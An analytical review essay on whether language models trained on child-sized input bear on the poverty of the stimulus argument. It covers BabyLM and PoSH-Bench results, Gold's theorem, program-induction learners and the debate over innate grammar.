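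Lan and colleagues tested seven models, including the two that Yedetore and colleagues had trained on CHILDES, whose training text they equate to about ten months of a child's input. They concluded that models trained on roughly as much language as children hear did not even approximate the right pattern. Bazin and colleagues report that on parasitic gaps, the CHILDES transformer scored 31% and the LSTM 49%. On across-the-board movement, the transformer scored 69% and the LSTM 21%. The transformer had therefore learned something about across-the-board movement, though 69% is still far from human judgments of such sentences.

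The networks might have failed only because they are poor learners. So Lan and colleagues retrained one model after adding extra examples of both constructions to its training text, and it improved considerably. They tentatively infer that the model was able to approximate the pattern and that ordinary text had contained too little evidence for it, which is consistent with the poverty of the stimulus argument.

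The retraining shows that the model could improve, but it doesn't show that ordinary text lacks the evidence. A better learner might find it in related sentences that this model couldn't use. Lan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They treat current networks as stand-ins for better general-purpose learners, and argue that any hidden biases probably favour language, since engineers developed the networks to do well on it. That seems a reasonable guess about networks in general, but it is less convincing for parasitic gaps, which engineers had no special reason to care about.

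### Do these results refute the argument?

Bazin and colleagues, who reviewed this research in September 2026, conclude that the BabyLM results do not refute the poverty of the stimulus argument. They name Piantadosi among those who think language models have refuted it. They also conclude that the models' failures don't prove that innate grammar is necessary.

One of their concerns is that models train on the same text repeatedly. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early challenges justified this by saying that people can go on learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence for it. The objection matters less to the poverty of the stimulus argument than to comparisons of how efficiently children and models learn, because a second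 pass over the same text adds no new sentences. If a model learned the right rule on its tenth pass, either the text already contained the evidence for that rule on the first pass or the model's own biases supplied the rule.

Bazin and colleagues also point out that researchers don't agree on what realistic data would be. Some studies use only transcribed speech and others use none, while the standard BabyLM corpus is 58% transcribed speech. The winning 10-million-word entry in 2025 used no speech to children. Even CHILDES mixes what children hear with a good deal of what they say. This weakens any claim that a particular BabyLM score shows what a child could learn. The claim is weakest for GPT-BERT's 86%, because so little of its training text was speech.

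Training on speech to children seems to make little difference. GPT-2-style models scored 61% on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues treat PoSH-Bench as an exception, because its child-oriented corpora gave higher average scores than Wikipedia. But most of that advantage comes from "wanna", which hardly appears in Wikipedia. Without "wanna", the transformers trained on 10 million words average 59% for the child-oriented text with the direct evidence removed and 58% for Wikipedia, and at 30 and 50 million words Wikipedia is ahead. Wikipedia also gave better results on yes/no questions at every corpus size, although Yang and colleagues write that the child-oriented text did.

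Bazin and colleagues argue that a model that learned the way children do should be affected by the kind of language it is trained on, so models and children must learn differently. The conclusion may be true, but their argument is weak evidence for it. As they acknowledge, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them and still learn their language. And if a model learns as much grammar from CHILDES as from Wikipedia, speech to children is no poorer than an encyclopaedia for learning the contrasts in BLiMP.

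Yang and colleagues are more favourable to Piantadosi. Their transformers scored above chance on all four constructions after 10 million words without direct evidence, and they count this as a challenge to the need for innate syntax. They do not require perfect scores, since people make mistakes too. They acknowledge that their models' scores on binding level off well below those of six-year-olds.

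Scoring above chance isn't enough, though. Children reliably settle on the right grammar, and a model that prefers the right sentence in 53% or 56% of pairs has not done that. With thousands of pairs, even a tiny preference can be statistically significant, and the four-word model shows that such a preference can arise without knowledge of structure. Bazin and colleagues are therefore right that these experiments don't refute the argument as a whole. Yang and colleagues' claim is strongest for islands like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", where the score reached 91% after 50 million words, provided that the result survives stricter tests like Chang's.

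## Would learning from little data show that no innate grammar is needed?

Suppose a model learned from 10 million words to ask "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" That would show that a child's input is enough for a learner with the model's inductive bias. Linguists would still want to know what that bias was and whether it amounted to innate grammar. The argument over how much bias a learner needs goes back to a theorem from 1967.

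### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that hears only correct sentences and guesses after each one which language they come from. The learner succeeds if it eventually makes the right guess and never changes it. For example, the possible languages might be tiny ones whose only sentences are ones such as "very old" and "very very old". Language 1 allows one "very", language 2 allows up to two, language 3 up to three, and so on without end. One more language has no limit.

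Gold proved that no learner can succeed on all of them. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) presents the proof as a strategy for fooling the learner. The strategy is to give the learner sentences from language 1 until it guesses language 1, then add the longer sentence from language 2 until it guesses language 2, and so on. If the learner never guesses the next language at some stage, it will keep hearing sentences from that language forever and fail to learn it. If it always moves on, it will hear every sentence of the unlimited language but never settle on a guess, so it will fail to learn that one.

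Many cognitive scientists concluded that children must start with innate limits on which languages they consider. Johnson shows that people on both sides have misread the theorem. It holds for every learner, whatever its memory or strategy, so a bias helps only if it rules out some of the languages. The difficulty arises when one language contains another, because no correct sentence from the smaller language can rule out the larger. Even an infinite set of languages is easy to learn if no two share a sentence, since the first sentence identifies the language.

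But Gold also required the learner to succeed on sentences in any order, including one chosen to mislead it. Yang and Piantadosi (2022) point out in *One model for the learning of language* that this means allowing for a parent who deliberately and endlessly misleads a child. With ordinary speakers, the sentences a learner doesn't hear are evidence too. If speakers of the unlimited language add each further "very" with probability one half, seven eighths of their sentences will have three or fewer. The chance of hearing 100 such sentences in a row is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. A learner who hears 100 in a row can therefore safely guess language 3.

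### A proof that learning is possible

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, prove that a learner that uses probabilities can learn to predict language and judge grammaticality without corrections or a list of permitted grammars. It finds the shortest computer program that could reproduce everything it has heard and uses that program to predict what comes next. With high probability, its predictions become accurate and its judgments of grammaticality become as good as one likes. Piantadosi cites this result against the claim that learning without strong constraints is provably impossible.

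Kodner and colleagues reply that he fails to mention two limits. The sentences must come from a computable probability distribution, meaning roughly that a computer supplied with random coin flips could have produced them. The learner must also perform uncomputable calculations, since no program can find the shortest program in every case.

The limit on the sentences barely weakens Piantadosi's argument, because a parent's speech presumably does come from such a process. The uncomputable calculations are a bigger problem, which Chater and Vitányi acknowledge. They also allow the learner as much data as it needs and say nothing about how fast it learns. So their proof counts against the strong claim that no amount of exposure would be enough, but not against the developmental claim that the language children actually hear is too little.

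### Does a large set of hypotheses require a lot of data?

Kodner and colleagues think the mathematics supports the poverty of the stimulus argument when time and data are limited. They say every known method for learning all computable languages needs an infeasible amount of both. Even Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, who are sympathetic to empiricism, recommend looking for algorithms that learn restricted families of grammars. On this view, a model that learns from child-sized input will succeed only because something restricts the grammars it can learn.

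Piantadosi replies that each bit of information can halve the number of likely hypotheses, so a learner that starts with many does not necessarily need much data. Twenty halvings reduce 1,048,576 grammars to one. At one bit per sentence, a child would need 697 sentences to learn the 697 bits that he and Mollica estimated for English syntax, and could hear that many in a morning.

Children obviously don't learn English in a morning, and one reason is that few sentences provide a whole new bit about grammar. How much a sentence helps a learner choose between two grammars depends on how much more probable one of them makes it:

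| What the child hears | How much more probable under the right rule | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the accordion out in the rain?" | Equally probable | 0 bits |
| A related sentence that slightly favours the right rule | 1% more | 0.014 bits |
| A sentence that clearly favours it | Twice as probable | 1 bit |
| "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" | Perhaps 1,000 times | 10 bits |

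The percentages and multiples are only illustrations, but they show what the two sides disagree about. It takes about 70 sentences that each slightly favour the right rule to provide one bit of evidence. A child who hears thousands of sentences a day could easily hear that many, provided that such sentences are common and the child can detect so slight a difference. Piantadosi is right that the size of the set of possible grammars doesn't determine how much data a learner needs. But his answer leaves out the time a learner would need to find a grammar that fits the evidence, when perhaps only one in a million million does.

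### A model that writes programs

Yuan Yang, a computer scientist, and Piantadosi built a learner of this kind. It reads strings of letters that stand for patterns in language and looks for a short program that could generate them. For example, in the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, every a needs its own b, much as every "if" in a nested sentence needs its own "then". The programs combine basic operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first letter of a string, flipping a coin, or calling the program itself again.

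The model rates each program H on the data D by Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) · P(D | H)

The learner favors simpler programs, which have a higher prior probability P(H), and programs that make the observed strings more probable, which have a higher likelihood P(D | H). Given the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, it found a program that puts an a at the front and a b at the end, then flips a weighted coin to decide whether to do the same again in the middle.

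Yang and Piantadosi tested the model on 56 simple patterns, along with artificial languages from psychology experiments. It usually needed little data, often fewer than ten strings. It learned the pattern abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc from about ten strings, while a learner that only memorised strings needed about 100,000 to do as well. It also learned the unlimited language a, aa, aaa and so on more easily than one that stops at three letters, because the unlimited one has a shorter program. Gold's example involves the same choice between a finite and an infinite language, and here the preference for simplicity leads the learner to the infinite one.

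The hardest test was a small English-like grammar whose strings used letters for parts of speech. One string stood for sentences like "The delightful accordionist by the old cafe knew that music heals." The model came close to the grammar after a few hundred strings. But it could only approximate another small grammar of English auxiliaries, the words at issue in the accordion question. Yang and Piantadosi left syntactic islands for future work.

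Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, object that Yuan Yang and Piantadosi tested their program-writing model on its training data and scored only its 25 most probable strings. They ran a much simpler model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it, and found that it sometimes scored higher. They also note that the program-writing model failed to learn the auxiliary grammar, which has only 35 sentences, after seven days of computing.

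In *Reply to Kodner et al* (2022), Piantadosi and Yang answer that the critics tried the simpler model only on languages that such models can handle. On patterns like aabb, which need unlimited memory, the simpler model fails and the program-writing model succeeds. This answers the comparison well. The complaint about training data also seems overstated, because a learner that had only stored its ten strings would have got full marks when tested on them, and the program-writing model scored far lower.

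The complaint about the 25 strings is more serious. For the English-like grammar, Yang and Piantadosi scored the top 100 strings instead, and *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* (2022) reports an estimated perfect score. But in the original paper they observe that the best programs for this grammar differ only on rare strings, and the poverty of the stimulus argument is about rare sentences. A learner could therefore get a perfect score on common strings and still choose the wrong rule for the accordion question.

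The experiment shows that a model can learn some patterns from very few examples even when it has to search a huge set of possible programs. It is weaker evidence that a child could learn English this way. The model didn't have to learn thousands of words, and the researchers don't claim that children search for programs as it does.

### When is a bias innate grammar?

The program-writing model has biases too. *Do Humans Use Push-Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center-Embedded Sequences?* highlights its "insert" operation, which puts one string into the middle of another. Yang and Piantadosi say they included it because it gives a concise way to build dependencies between distant words. The operation makes nested sentences easier to learn, though it contains no nouns, verbs or rules for questions.

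Yang and Piantadosi think it is no more extravagant to suppose that a child is born able to consider infinitely many programs than to suppose the child is born with one grammar. They borrow an example from Jorge Luis Borges, who imagined a library containing every possible book. A few words ("all possible books") describe the whole library, while describing one typical book takes a whole book. Similarly, a few operations that can generate every grammar may require less innate information than a detailed list of permitted ones. This is a good reply to anyone who measures innateness by counting hypotheses, but it doesn't establish which arrangement children have.

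Kodner and colleagues use the term "Universal Grammar" broadly, and suggest that it covers the biases and memory limits Piantadosi has in mind. They are right that neural networks are not blank slates. They cite a 2020 experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several networks on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a word-order rule. Transformers apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, while networks without attention inferred the word-order rule, although nobody had programmed either rule into them.

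Piantadosi calls the inference to Universal Grammar "deeply mistaken". He accepts that learning language requires some principles, and asks whether they are innate, specific to language, and of the form that Chomsky and like-minded theorists have proposed. He says that one network architecture working better than another doesn't show that Chomsky's theory is right.

His first two conditions are the right ones for deciding whether a bias is innate grammar. If every bias counted, Universal Grammar would exist by definition, since no learner can generalise without some bias. But the condition about form is too strict. If children turned out to have an inborn bias that worked only for language, Chomskyans would be right that grammar is innate, even if the bias looked nothing like the constraints in their textbooks.

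PoSH-Bench's third experiment supplies some cases. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 10 million words, with the direct evidence removed, and added three biases:

- **Nested brackets.** The model first spent 2,000 training steps on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. It then moved on to English.
- **Syntax trees.** A parsing program drew a tree for each training sentence, and the researchers pushed the model to attend to words that were close together in the tree.
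- **Fading recency.** The model began with a penalty for attending to distant words, to imitate a young child's short memory. The penalty shrank by 40% with each pass through the text, so by the tenth pass it was about 1% of what it had been on the first.

The trees gave the best overall scores on BLiMP and two similar tests, and the recency bias came next. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with questions and binding but not with islands, while brackets and recency together helped with islands.

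Yang and colleagues describe two of the biases as specific to language and one as general. The recency bias is clearly general, because people forget telephone numbers as well as sentences. Kodner and colleagues use "Universal Grammar" so broadly that it would include even this bias, which seems a good reason to reject their usage. The trees are specific to language, but no child is born with a parser for English, so improvement from them shows only that information about structure helps once someone supplies it, not that children have innate grammar.

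The brackets are harder to classify. They resemble clauses inside clauses, but arithmetic has brackets too, and people break plans into smaller plans. Piantadosi points to evidence that other primates and even crows can handle hierarchical patterns. If the ability to learn such patterns is inborn but also used for arithmetic and planning, it is an innate bias but not innate grammar.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) give a neural network a bias in another way. They first train it on many artificial languages drawn from a Bayesian model, so that it takes on that model's preferences. It can then learn formal patterns from few examples, and some English syntax from ordinary sentences. The network has these preferences before it is trained on English, so Kodner and colleagues could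 call them Universal Grammar. On Piantadosi's test, whether they count as Universal Grammar depends on whether they would also help a learner outside language, and success on English doesn't show whether they would.

Researchers can test this by looking for the same bias in other tasks. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* describes a model that infers which program most likely produced each response in a pattern-finding task. Its operations resemble those in Yang and Piantadosi's model and were chosen to be general, drawing on models of counting and kinship as well as syntax. Such work makes it more plausible that children could use general tools to learn grammar, but it doesn't show that those tools are enough to learn islands or binding.

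### Languages that nobody speaks

Several of Piantadosi's critics object that language models can also learn "impossible" languages, with patterns no human language has. If a model would learn English no more readily than a language that forms questions by reversing every sentence, it can't explain why no people speak that way.

Piantadosi finds it ironic that linguists who once said learning was impossible now complain both that it works too well and that models need too much data. But these complaints are compatible, since a learner might need so much English because it considers many patterns that a child never would.

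His better reply is that the test should be how much data a model needs to learn each kind of language. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained on English with models trained on artificially altered versions of it, such as shuffled or reversed sentences. They found that the models learned ordinary English more efficiently. So a model that can eventually learn an impossible language may still have a bias against it. Those experiments don't show that the same languages are hard for models and children.

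A pattern that no language has may still be learnable. Yang and Piantadosi give the example of a language with only two sentences, which would be very easy to learn. Nobody speaks one because it would be useless. Piantadosi argues that communication, memory and culture could explain many of the patterns that languages share, and that linguists who assume from the start that a pattern is innate may never discover those causes.

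### Children who go beyond their input

Children sometimes make a language more regular than the one they hear. In 2005 Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught adults and children an invented language in which a small word appeared with nouns only some of the time. Adults tended to use the word about as often as they had heard it, while many of the children settled on a consistent rule of their own.

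This is a problem for the idea that children simply learn to predict what they hear. If the word appears 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 60% has an average error of 0.97 bits. A model that treats the word as almost required, and gives it a probability of 95%, has an average error of 1.77 bits. Training by prediction therefore pushes a model towards copying the inconsistency that these children removed.

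One reply is that a learner who expects the word 60% of the time, but always says whatever is most likely, will use it every time. Newport has also proposed that children's limited memory can help them learn. A child who can't keep track of the exceptions may lose them. Neither explanation requires a bias specific to language, but both add something to learning from the statistics of the input. To find out whether innate grammar also plays a part, researchers could give children equally inconsistent patterns of sounds or shapes and see whether they make those as regular.
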